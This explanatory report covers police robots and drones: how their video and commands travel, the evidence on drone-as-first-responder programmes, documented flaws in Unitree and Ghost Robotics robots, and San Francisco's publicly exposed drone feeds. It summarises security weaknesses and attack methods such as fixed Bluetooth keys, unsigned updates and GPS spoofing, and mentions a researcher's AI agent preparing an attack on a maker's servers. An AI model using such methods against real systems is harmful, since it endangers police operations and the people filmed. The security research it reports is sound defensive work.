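# Security and Accountability of Police Robots and Drones

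## What police robots and drones are, and how their data travels

Police use robots and drones to look into a place, enter it or handle something there without first sending a person. A ground robot moves on wheels, tracks or legs. A drone is an aircraft with no one aboard, and official documents call the aircraft and its ground equipment an unmanned aircraft system, or UAS. Officers steer most of these machines from a distance, though some can now fly to an address, patrol an area or follow a person with little help. Almost all carry cameras, and many send their video over a mobile network and through software that a private company runs. An outsider who breaks into the machine, the network or the software may be able to watch the video or interfere with the machine. Months later, a court or an auditor may need to work out what the machine recorded and who was in charge of it.

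### The machines

Police first used robots for bomb disposal. American forces began to acquire them in the early 1990s through a federal programme that passed on military equipment, according to *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications* by the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center (CJTTEC), which writes technology guides for police with backing from the US Department of Justice. Most of those early robots ran on wheels or tracks. Seattle's bomb squad still has five tracked robots, some of them nearly 20 years old. The Seattle Police Foundation's *Arson Bomb Squad Robot* puts the squad's workload at about 200 chemical, biological or explosive incidents a year.

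In 2026 the squad added Spot, a robot dog made by Boston Dynamics. It cost $360,000, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). The city council approved money from a Federal Emergency Management Agency grant in April 2026, after a review of privacy and security risks. Focal News' *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026) reports that the grant covered only part of the price. Spot weighs less than 100 pounds and climbs stairs. It carries a 360-degree camera, a microphone and an arm, and technicians can operate it from up to a mile away, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). An operator can use the arm to open a door, or to pick up a suspected bomb and put it in a safe container. Seattle's police say the robot does not use AI to make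 independent decisions. However, software places a robot dog's feet and keeps it upright, so walking is an autonomous function, meaning one the machine carries out without moment-to-moment human control.

Prices for the same model vary widely. The basic robot starts at around $100,000, according to The Star's *A US$100,000 robot dog is becoming standard in policing* (2025), and extra sensors or an arm can add tens of thousands. Portland's police agencies paid about $150,000 in November 2024, according to KYKN's *Portland Police Agencies Introduce Advanced 4-Legged Robot* (2025). Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) puts the Massachusetts State Police's two robots at about $250,000 each.

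A patrol robot moves around a fixed area and films it. New York's police tried one, the wheeled Knightscope K5, in the Times Square subway station in September 2023 and withdrew it within months.

Police drones differ mainly in where they are kept between flights. The local television station KGTV reported that 14 police pilots in Oceanside, California, have carried drones in their vehicles and launched them by hand only after arriving near a scene. A docked drone is kept in a powered box, often on a roof, where it can take off, land and recharge with hardly any help. Police in Miami Beach use a docked model, the Skydio X10. Officers still pilot most missions manually, but the department is testing a feature in which an officer's body camera broadcasts its position and a drone takes off and flies to the officer by itself.

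### How a drone answers an emergency call

A drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programme sends a drone to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder* divides the work into five stages: triage, deployment, monitoring, return and documentation.

Staff decide whether to send a drone by listening to emergency calls. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a city of about 60,000 people, a communications operator hears each call live and considers whether an aerial view would help, whether the drone can see the location, and whether more information would make officers safer. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the drone pilots listen to the calls themselves, so they can launch before a dispatcher has finished processing one. Bad weather or a distant address can rule out a flight. When several calls compete for a drone, staff have to choose between them, and they may divert a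 drone in flight to a more urgent call.

A pilot on the roof can launch the drone by hand, as in Brookhaven, or a pilot in a control room can launch it remotely. Software can also launch it when a sensor such as a gunshot detector goes off. In all three cases, US rules require a certified remote pilot, who is legally responsible for the flight.

Once the drone is overhead, its camera streams video to dispatchers, supervisors and the officers on their way. In Miami Beach, a civilian flies the drone and studies the video, while a sworn officer relays what they see by radio. Pilots in Montgomery County can also phone the caller. If the video shows that nobody needs to respond in person, the pilot can close the call.

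The drone then flies back, on command or automatically, and staff check it for damage by eye or through the dock's cameras. It may not be ready to fly again immediately. Police in Redmond, Washington, complained that their docks cannot swap batteries quickly. Finally, staff log the mission in the department's records, and the video can go to its digital evidence system. Many departments also publish a flight history. Brookhaven's includes a map of the route, the address and a summary of the incident.

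### How many departments fly them

Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) counted 1,500 police and sheriff's departments flying drones by late 2024, up 150 per cent since 2018. CJTTEC estimated the number at 1,700 agencies, of which only several dozen ran drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programmes.

The second number is probably out of date, because the main legal obstacle to longer flights has eased. Under the ordinary rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, which limits flights to about 1 to 1.5 miles from the launch site. Flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the pilot cannot see the aircraft directly, can extend that to 3 miles or more, but it requires a federal waiver. Applications often took months before April 2025, but since then the FAA has approved most of them within a week.

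*Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026), Techdirt's reprint of an article by Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, shows the effect of the faster process. Lipton obtained an FAA list under freedom-of-information law. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire and emergency services, had received the waivers under that process. From 2018 to April 2025, the FAA had granted 976 waivers in all.

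The first figure is the number of agencies, and the second is the number of waivers. Under the old system one agency could hold several waivers, so fewer than 976 agencies may have held the 976 waivers. A waiver shows that an agency wanted a programme enough to apply, but not that it is flying a drone.

More programmes have started since February. Tucson's police and fire departments launched one and expect its drones to reach a scene in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026), published on December 2. In Canada, the Calgary Police Service (2026) began a 90-day trial with two drones in September.

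### What departments hope to gain, and the evidence

Departments want drones chiefly because they have too few officers and respond too slowly. CJTTEC cites New Orleans, where the average police response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023, and New York, where it rose from 18 to 33. In one survey of roughly 180 agencies, the number of sworn officers fell by about 5 per cent between January 2020 and January 2023. Drones may also improve safety, because an early look at a dangerous scene gives officers more time to think and so makes a violent confrontation less likely, according to Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders*.

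Oceanside's drone trial is a good test of the promised speed because the police department made a forecast beforehand. It told the city council that drones could cut its average response from around 5 minutes to between 60 and 90 seconds, a reduction of at least 70 per cent. The trial began in August 2025 with one drone on a downtown roof. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reported that, thirteen months later, the department was adding two more drones after the pilot had halved response times for top-priority calls. The gain is large but smaller than the forecast, although the two figures may not cover the same calls.

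Reported drone response times depend heavily on when timing starts. Axios reports that drones in Chula Vista, California, which pioneered these programmes, take four to five minutes on average, compared with six to nine for officers. An earlier Police1 article, citing the city's website, gives under two minutes for drones and about six for officers. Montgomery County's public dashboard showed drones arriving in just over one minute on average, according to WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024). A later study of the same programme measured 4.6 minutes from the moment of the call.

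The best evidence so far on drones as first responders (DFR) comes from a trial run by Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer. The university's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls it the first randomised controlled trial of DFR. The trial covered 652 drone deployments between December 2025 and April 2026. The median arrival time was 4.6 minutes after the call for drones and 12.3 minutes for patrols. When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74 per cent of the time. In 19.5 per cent of deployments, the pilot decided that no officer needed to come. Response times also improved on calls without a drone, which fits the idea that drones free officers for other work.

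These are early findings from one county, and the university's account does not explain how the trial assigned calls to drones. A drone's arrival is also worth less than an officer's, since a drone cannot arrest anyone or treat a wound. The 19.5 per cent figure counts pilots' decisions and does not measure how often those decisions were right. Mourtgos has left use of force, workload and cost to a second study.

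*Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), by the drone manufacturer Brinc, reports 1,529 flights in Schenectady, New York, and 497 calls that never needed a ground unit. That is about a third of flights, compared with Mourtgos's figure of a fifth. Both figures could be accurate, since the cities and the mix of calls differ, but Brinc, unlike Mourtgos, sells the drones and so has a financial interest in a high figure.

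San Francisco's police registered a drone trial for the summer of 2026. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) describes a design in which the pilot flips a coin for each eligible low-priority call to decide whether to send the drone. Random assignment is a sound method, but a pilot who flips the coin alone can ignore the result. The focus on minor calls is useful because departments tend to justify drones by citing armed suspects and serious crashes, while many flights respond to complaints about loud music or concern homeless people.

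The evidence on robot dogs consists of individual incidents. In Massachusetts, troopers sent a Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers, and police later used tear gas to arrest him. The robot's operator told reporters, "It did its job." Honolulu Civil Beat (2025) found that Honolulu's police had not used their Spot since 2021. Seattle's police have not disclosed how often they use theirs, though they already plan to buy a second. *Kan. City OKs $340K Robot Dog for Police After Narrow Council Vote* reports that Wichita's council approved a $340,000 robot dog by four votes to three and required the police to report on its use and effectiveness.

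### Where the video goes, and what can go wrong

Security engineers distinguish three kinds of harm to a system like this. Strangers can see confidential data, for example by watching a live stream or copying a recording. Someone can alter a record or a command, so that a file no longer shows what the camera saw or a drone goes where its pilot did not send it. The machine, its link or its recordings can also become unavailable when the police need them. A defence against one of these harms may not protect against the others. Encryption, for example, hides video from strangers but does not help a drone that has lost its signal.

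When a drone flies from its dock to a burglary, its data begins with video from the camera and telemetry, the drone's own record of its position, height, speed, heading and battery state. The police own the aircraft and point the camera, but the maker writes the firmware, the built-in software that runs the machine. A maker can also keep some control over a robot after selling it. Boston Dynamics' contracts let the company remotely shut down a Spot robot if a police agency arms it.

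The video leaves the drone by radio. Skydio's docks have their own radio units, and when the drone flies out of their range, the connection moves to a telephone company's 4G or 5G network. The pilot's commands travel the other way over the same connection, so a fault there can cut off both the video and the pilot's control. Even without an attack, dense wireless traffic in a city can weaken the signal. The dock itself may be on private property. In Asheville, North Carolina, businesses host police docks on their roofs in return for extra security and access to aerial data.

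The controller comes next, and for a docked drone it is usually flight software on a computer in the control room. Brinc's version runs in an ordinary web browser. Such software lets one user take over a flight from another, so anyone logged in with the right permissions can control the aircraft. A stolen password could therefore let an intruder give false commands as well as watch.

That screen connects to the vendor cloud, the supplier's online service that relays video and commands or stores recordings. The department decides who gets an account, and the supplier runs the servers. The company that holds the video may not be the one that built the drone. For example, Flock Safety and Axon, two large police-technology companies, operate other manufacturers' drones through their own software.

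From the cloud, the stream goes to viewers who may include dispatchers, supervisors, officers at terminals in patrol cars and analysts in a real-time crime centre, a room where police watch many video and data feeds together. The department chooses these people, but each extra screen or shared link is another place where video can leak, as footage from San Francisco's police drones did. Programs can also process the video. Flock was able to turn its drones into licence-plate readers with very little additional software, which changed what the video revealed without changing the camera.

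The last stop is the evidence store, often another company's online service, such as Axon's Evidence.com. The department decides how long to keep each recording (the retention period) and who may open it. Alteration matters most at this stage because a prosecutor or defence lawyer may rely on the copy long after the flight. A missing recording can damage a case as much as an altered one, and if the upload failed, nobody may notice until a lawyer asks for the file.

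## How attackers can take over a police robot or drone

An attacker has taken over a robot or drone once they can command it without the owner's permission. In the most serious cases they gain root access, which is complete control of the machine's computer and usually of its cameras, microphones and motors. A smaller break-in can also endanger officers, because someone who can only watch a robot's video during a siege can see where the police are standing.

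Attackers rarely need to touch the machine. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that, of 1,134 assessed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, attackers could use 897 over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, while only 8 required contact with the hardware. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, assessed the flaws and launched a public database of such flaws on 2 December 2026.

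### The ways in

A new robot needs its owner's Wi-Fi password before it can go online. Some makers include a short-range Bluetooth radio so that a phone app can send the robot the network's name and password. The robot should accept these only from a phone that the owner has approved. Without that check, anyone in range may be able to move the robot onto their own network, and a further mistake in the set-up software can give them root access. The owner needs the radio only for a few minutes during set-up, but an attacker could use it whenever it is switched on.

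Attackers can use a remote-access service from much farther away. Makers install these services so that their engineers can repair a robot or its owner can reach it over the internet. The service has to check who is connecting and whether that person owns the robot. A stranger can connect from anywhere if the service doesn't require a login, and any customer can reach other customers' machines if it doesn't check ownership. Shark's robot vacuum cleaners had a fault of this kind until July 2026, which a researcher showed by using the digital certificate from one vacuum to control another.

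An attacker who tampers with a firmware update can keep control of a robot for longer, because altered firmware can survive a restart and block later repairs. Makers usually protect updates with digital signatures. The maker signs each update with a secret key that never leaves the company, and the robot checks the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures. Unitree, a Chinese maker of low-cost robots, relied on encryption instead, and outsiders could obtain the key material. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker could therefore alter an update and a Unitree robot would still accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every model the company was selling in February 2026. However, nobody had published a way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker would first have to trick the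 owner or break in another way.

The link that carries the operator's commands to the machine needs encryption, so that outsiders cannot read the traffic, and authentication, so that the machine accepts commands only from its own controller. The Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics, accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network. A version that Spanish researchers examined had neither encryption nor authentication on its control link. An attacker could record genuine commands, imitate the operator's tablet and take full control, according to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency.

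INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three more flaws, which researchers found in a later version of the robot's control app. An attacker on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras and steer it without logging in. A modified copy of the app could join a session unnoticed while the real operator was still connected. An attacker could also disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix for either set of flaws when it published them. The Vision 60 is mainly a robot for armed forces and security teams, but its flaws matter to police because any maker could repeat the same design mistakes.

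Even a well-protected radio link can fail if an attacker jams it by drowning the signal in noise. The operator loses control of the machine, though the attacker does not gain it. The machine then responds as its maker programmed it to when the signal is lost. A ground robot can stop where it is, but a drone has to hover, land or fly home.

Satellite positioning is open to jamming too, because the signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. In a spoofing attack, a transmitter sends imitation signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin, so spoofing is hard to detect from the signal alone. It can pull a drone off its route or send it "home" to the wrong place, although it does not give the attacker access to the camera or software. It would also put false positions into the telemetry that a court might later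 rely on. A pilot watching the video may notice that the streets do not match the map, but a drone flying a programmed route with little supervision has less protection. Makers can reduce the risk by comparing the satellite position with what the cameras and motion sensors record. The 2026 Vision 60 flaws gave access to the robot's GPS controls through its own software, so an attacker may not need a false signal.

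Physical access is the least common way in, but police send robots towards people who may grab them, and some police drone docks stand on private roofs. The Vision 60 version in the 2025 advisory had three network sockets and a USB port, none of which required a login. An attacker could plug in a small Wi-Fi transmitter and then read all the robot's data from a distance. A stolen robot may also help an attacker reach other robots. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) reported that every program on Unitree's G1 humanoid could read a private key stored on the robot, and that every unit had the same login details for the maker's servers. He did not use them to break in.

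### Unitree's record in 2025 and 2026

Security researchers have studied Unitree's robots closely, partly because the company's basic robot dog costs only a few thousand dollars, far less than a Spot.

In the first major finding, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on its Go1 robot dog without telling customers. Anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where Go1 robots were, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. If a robot was online, a stranger could watch its live camera without logging in. If the owner had also not changed the default password on the robot's computer, the stranger could take full control. The researchers confirmed the flaw by testing it on each other's robots. It is listed as CVE-2025-2894 in the public catalogue of known software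 flaws.

Makris could not tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had been careless. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security, but the technical evidence does not show whether it was intentional. Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key to another company's service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. Unitree shut the service down, which closed this route without owners having to do anything. It also said that newer models such as the Go2 had a more secure version and were unaffected.

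The Go2 had a different serious flaw. On 20 September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn (CVE-2025-35027), an attack through the Bluetooth connection used to set up the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Anyone with the keys could pass as an authorised user. The robot then failed to check the network details it received, which gave an attacker root access. The published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could also hide a program that copied data and blocked firmware updates.

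The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them "in the near future". The official entry, GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025), lists Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8 and G1 firmware up to 1.4.4 as affected. Neither the entry nor Unitree's statement gives the fixed version, so owners had no simple way to check whether their robot was safe.

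That same month, Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, published his study of the G1. He took one apart, copied its software and watched its network traffic. The robot was sending reports to servers in China every 300 seconds without the user's permission (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*).

The contents of the reports are less certain. The summary of Mayoral-Vilches's study includes sound and images among the data sent, but the study's conclusions list only battery readings, motion-sensor data, motor positions and the status of the robot's software. IEEE Spectrum said only that the stream "could potentially include" audio and visual data. The evidence for regular status reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that Unitree was collecting video. Status reports are still a concern for police, because they can reveal when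 a force is using its robot and how the robot is moving.

Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI agent on the robot, which mapped Unitree's servers and prepared an attack on them without carrying it out. He argues that only defensive AI can protect such machines. His company develops AI security software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The study gave the G1's security a grade of B, and his paper with Makris and Finisterre called the robot's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

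An attack over Bluetooth requires someone to be near the robot. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao avoided that limit by using a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. They described the attack in December 2025 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two more flaws in the Go2 that gave an attacker root access, one in firmware version 1.1.7 and the other in version 1.1.11. The attacker's program would run whenever someone pressed a chosen button on the robot's controller. In May, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported on tests by Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology. Jordan could still run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password field, and he saw suspicious traffic to Chinese servers. Posch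 does not give the firmware version, so the robot may have lacked an update that was already available.

Another flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, emerged in October and affected Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists it as not known to have been exploited. A police force that had updated its Go2 to one of these versions after UniPwn would have been exposed again.

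Unitree handled the next G1 flaws much better. Olivier Laflamme, who had also found the February Go2 flaws, spent about three months on the humanoid and published his results on 27 August 2026. One attack began over Bluetooth. Each robot had its own secret key, but Unitree's cloud service would give it to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. A nearby attacker could use the key and other flaws in the set-up software to gain root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. The other attack worked over a network and needed no login, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026).

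An attack on the G1, a robot that weighs about 90 pounds, could have physical consequences. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could spy through the robot, alter its movements or switch off its collision detection.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him at least $5,000. He described working with the company as close to ideal. The check stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it, but an attacker who already had a robot's key could still use the Bluetooth route, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Fixing the rest required new firmware. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it.

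### Attacks that spread between robots

Both UniPwn and the G1 Bluetooth attack exploit "wormable" flaws, meaning the attacks could in principle spread from robot to robot without further help from the attacker. A compromised robot can use its own Bluetooth radio to attack others in range.

With a wormable flaw, an attacker needs to get close to only one of a police force's robots, perhaps at a public demonstration, rather than to each of them. The infection could spread to the others when officers park them together to charge, and the force could then lose its spare robots at the same time as the one it was using. Robots from different forces could also infect each other at joint training. Buying a second model from the same maker may not help, since Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids use firmware that descends from the same code.

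There is little evidence so far that an attack could spread through many robots. Laflamme passed his attack between two G1s in one room. Novel Bits, a newsletter about Bluetooth, repeated the claim that it could continue from robot to robot "indefinitely", but a test on two robots is not enough to establish that. Makris and Finisterre said that UniPwn could create a network of infected robots, but their published demonstration restarted a single machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated UniPwn's technical impact as "total" but recorded, without giving a reason, that attackers could not automate the attack. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that any real outbreak would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots.

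Researchers have shown that one robot can take over another nearby robot of the same model. None of these studies showed an infection spreading through a fleet, or between a robot dog and a humanoid. A police force with only one robot faces little risk from spread, but the original attack would still work on that robot.

### Nottinghamshire's trial

UniPwn became public while Nottinghamshire Police, a British force, was apparently testing one of the affected robots. In August 2025 the force began a 12-week trial of a robot dog with its firearms training team. It hoped to send the robot into sieges and hostage situations so that an officer would not have to go in first. Each unit cost £24,000, according to the BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout*. The robot carried a loudspeaker, a laser scanner and an AI camera meant to recognise weapons such as handguns and knives. Jacques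 (2025), in *Nottinghamshire Police firearms officers trial ‘revolutionary’ robot dog*, adds that it had thermal cameras and could scan a building's interior in 3D. The force said it had no plans to arm it.

Police Oracle's *The robot dog being tested in-force which could enter service by 2026* reports that the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser paid for the robot. The force planned to send its findings to the Home Office and said that robot dogs could enter service across the country by 2026 if the trial succeeded.

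The BBC credited the design to Nathan Wallace, a 22-year-old engineer from the county, and did not name the maker of the underlying machine. Makris identified it to IEEE Spectrum as a Unitree Go2 and said UniPwn could compromise it. He and Finisterre had tried to warn the force before publishing. "They ignored us," he said. IEEE Spectrum's article includes no response from the force.

If the trial ran on schedule, officers were still using the robot when the attack method became public, but that does not mean anyone attacked it. The force may have turned off Bluetooth or kept the robot off the internet, and an attacker would have had to come within radio range. Access is also easier to control at a training site than during a siege in a residential street. The unanswered warning is still serious because the robot is meant for sieges, where an attacker could use its video and building scan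 to follow the officers' preparations. With root access, the attacker might also alter the video so that a room with an armed person inside looked empty.

### Police use and known attacks

The findings on Unitree and Ghost Robotics robots do not show how secure other makers' machines are, including Spot, drones made by Skydio, DJI or Brinc, and Knightscope's patrol robots. Most American police robot dogs are Spots. Around 60 US departments use one, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025).

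Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A researcher who can buy a Go2 with personal savings is unlikely to be able to do the same with a Spot, so having fewer publicized flaws doesn't show that the expensive machines are safer. A department therefore needs test results for its own model and firmware version.

Researchers carried out the attacks described so far on test machines, and none of these accounts reports the hijacking of a police robot on duty. The official entry for UniPwn records only a published demonstration, and INCIBE recorded no exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws. This is somewhat reassuring, but an intrusion might go unnoticed and therefore unreported. A stranger could have watched a Go1's camera through Unitree's service without the owner's knowledge, and one of the Vision 60 flaws let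 an intruder join a session while the operator kept working normally.

### Defending the machine

Signed firmware would remove the weakness in Unitree's updates. The robot should check the signature when it installs an update and each time it starts, and refuse to run altered software. It should also reject old versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall genuine firmware with a known flaw. Signing would not have prevented several of the flaws in the Go2 and G1, because they were mistakes in Unitree's own firmware and a signature proves only where software came from.

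Each robot should have its own keys, so that someone who extracts the keys from one cannot use them on the rest. UniPwn exploited the lack of this protection. Unique keys did not prevent the later G1 attack, because Unitree's cloud service gave them to unauthorized people. The maker has to protect its copies of the keys as carefully as the copies on the robots, and a department needs a way to replace the keys after a theft.

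A department can arrange network isolation itself. Mayoral-Vilches recommends placing a robot on a separate network, blocking its connections to the maker's servers and monitoring the rest of its traffic. For the most sensitive work, he suggests disconnecting it from all networks. This would suit a bomb-disposal robot that an officer steers from nearby. A docked drone that answers emergency calls cannot be isolated this way if its commands and video pass through the vendor's cloud, so its security depends much more on the vendor.

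Keeping a robot off the internet also does not protect its Bluetooth radio. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to turn Bluetooth off, but Unitree gave them no easy way to do so. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum. Few police departments have the staff for that, and an unofficial change could complicate the warranty or a later investigation. It would be simple to require makers to include a switch that disables the Bluetooth radio used for set-up.

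A ground robot should have an independent stop control in case its other defences fail. The 2026 Vision 60 flaws gave an attacker access to the emergency stop and a way to lock out the operator. An officer locked out this way could not use a stop button in the same app. The independent control should cut power to the motors through separate wiring or a separate radio, whatever the main computer is doing. It also needs its own authentication, because an attacker who can trigger it could halt a robot in the middle of a rescue.

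Drones are harder to stop safely because cutting the motors would drop the aircraft on anyone underneath. A better design has a separate flight controller that can land the drone or bring it home even if an attacker has compromised the computer that handles video and communications. That controller still has to navigate, so spoofed satellite signals could also send the drone off course.

Outside testing has found problems that Unitree either missed or left in place. Testing is most useful before purchase, while the department can still demand a repair or choose another machine. The Go2's history shows that the tests need repeating after major updates. They should also cover the phone app and the cloud service, because testing the robot alone in a laboratory would not have revealed the missing ownership check that exposed the G1.

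AI is making this kind of testing easier. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic demonstrated that its Claude models could find "logic bugs", in which software does the wrong thing without crashing. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that when Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a body of code without hints, it found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. The G1's missing ownership check was this general type of mistake. Attackers can use similar tools, so flaws that once stayed hidden because few people had time to look for them may now be found much sooner.

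In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, 127 of the 255 robot-specific flaws (about 50 per cent) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent of those in AI software. Some of the others may have fixes that the group could not confirm. Even so, a buyer cannot assume that a robot's flaws will be fixed as routinely as an office computer's.

Repairs also depend on someone reading the warning. Makris and Finisterre spent months trying to reach Unitree about UniPwn, then published before there was a fix. A year later the company answered Laflamme, paid him and corrected its cloud service before the public learned of the problem. Police forces also need a published security contact, and a named person who can take a robot out of service until it is safe. The maker of a flawed robot may not know which forces use it, and the first person to realize that a force is affected may be a researcher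 who notices the robot on the local news, as happened in Nottinghamshire.

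## How police video leaks through sharing links and cloud accounts

If police put a drone's video at a web address anyone can open, strangers can watch it without breaking into the drone. San Francisco's police did this for about six months, through a link meant for law enforcement. Two security researchers found the link in June 2026, recorded what it showed and gave the recordings to WIRED, a technology magazine, which published its report on 13 July.

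### A link with no password

The drones were Skydio X10s, and the link came from ReadyLink, a feature of Skydio's cloud software. A user chooses one drone or every drone in the organisation, sets a start and end date, and gets a web address to share. Up to 100 people can watch in a browser without an account. A PIN of four to six digits is optional. According to Skydio's instructions, administrators, pilots and ordinary users of the cloud software can all create links.

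Police mostly use these links to show officers a scene while they are on their way. Senior officers and city leaders also use them to follow major operations. Both uses work best with a link that opens quickly on any phone.

In December 2025 someone at the department created a link that was set to expire after a year and required no PIN. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site that summarised WIRED's findings, reported that the address later appeared in AlienVault Open Threat Exchange, a public collection of web addresses that security researchers routinely search. Skydio's chief executive said only that the link "somehow made it to the open internet". Some security tools save the addresses they check for malware, so someone may have published it by accident.

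The researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found the link in mid-June with a standard search tool while examining Skydio's public web addresses. It opened live feeds from five drones, which they watched for about two days, according to *Five Live SFPD Drone Feeds Were Publicly Available Online for Six Months* (Maxwell, 2026). They also told WIRED reporter Andy Greenberg what they had found. In KQED's radio discussion *Drones, Plate Readers, and AI Facial Recognition* (2026), Greenberg recalled sounding so alarmed that they quickly reported the link to Skydio. The company alerted the police, and the link soon stopped working.

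Each drone sent colour and thermal video, and a third camera showed its rooftop dock. The page also showed live telemetry and the names and email addresses of six police pilots. A suspect with the link could have seen where the police were searching and moved away. An attacker could have emailed the pilots a fake login page to steal the passwords they use to fly the drones. None of the reports suggests that the link itself let a viewer steer a drone or change a recording.

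### What the recordings showed

Some of the flights were the kind that departments like to publicise. Four drones followed a suspected car-parts thief across the city within an hour, until officers tackled him at an apartment complex. Other drones filmed people who had little or nothing to do with a crime. One filmed through the windows of a high-rise flat while officers checked on someone's well-being. Another hovered over an alley where homeless people live, and a third lingered on a young person wearing headphones on a roof after a call about a prowler.

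WIRED ran the colour videos through object-detection software and found hundreds of people and vehicles, including 34 people in one frame above a downtown junction. Dozens of faces were clear. The drones recorded much of this on the way to and from calls, because their cameras streamed from take-off to landing.

An analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) watched video of the flights at WIRED's request and could see furniture, a carpet and people inside apartments. The police log gave the reason for one flight as a suspicious person in a vehicle. In the video, the drone follows two men in a car as they drive around and pause in a driveway, then zooms in through the open sunroof until the passenger's phone screen is visible. The analyst began to find the men suspicious too. The men then parked, took a basketball out of the boot and walked to a court, and the drone flew back.

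The analyst also noticed that nobody in the videos looked up. WIRED's reporters reported that the drones flew at about 300 to 400 feet on the way to a call, high and quiet enough to go unnoticed. People who don't know a police drone filmed them can't complain when the video leaks, so the department has to find such leaks itself.

### How much video, and how many flights

Published accounts disagree about the size of the leak. DroneXL describes an archive of roughly 48 hours of drone operations, and the ACLU calls it 48 hours of flight video. Greenberg told KQED that the researchers had recorded "about 40 hours" of footage but mentioned three hours of total flight time in the same interview. The ACLU's analyst also watched just over three hours of flights.

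The larger figures most likely describe how long the researchers monitored the link, and the smaller one describes how long the drones flew. The archive held 60 videos from 20 flights, with three camera views of each. Three hours over 20 flights is about nine minutes per flight, which is plausible. Even counting the three views separately gives only nine or ten hours of video, well short of 40.

DroneXL reports more than 1,400 police drone launches in San Francisco between May 2024 and March 2026. However, Government Technology's *San Francisco Police Used Drones Nearly 1,400 Times Since 2024*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle analysis, counted 1,371 flights by the end of August 2025. DroneXL's figure therefore seems to have the wrong end date, and it misses the months when the programme grew fastest.

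Police flight logs show a much higher total. AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA*, which republishes the city's data, lists 7,481 flights from 16 May 2024 to 30 June 2026. *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), reports about 350 flights in 2024, more than 1,100 from January to August 2025 and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026. The remaining flights, about 2,500, fall in the five months the EFF figures don't cover. That is about 500 a month, which is consistent with a programme that was still growing.

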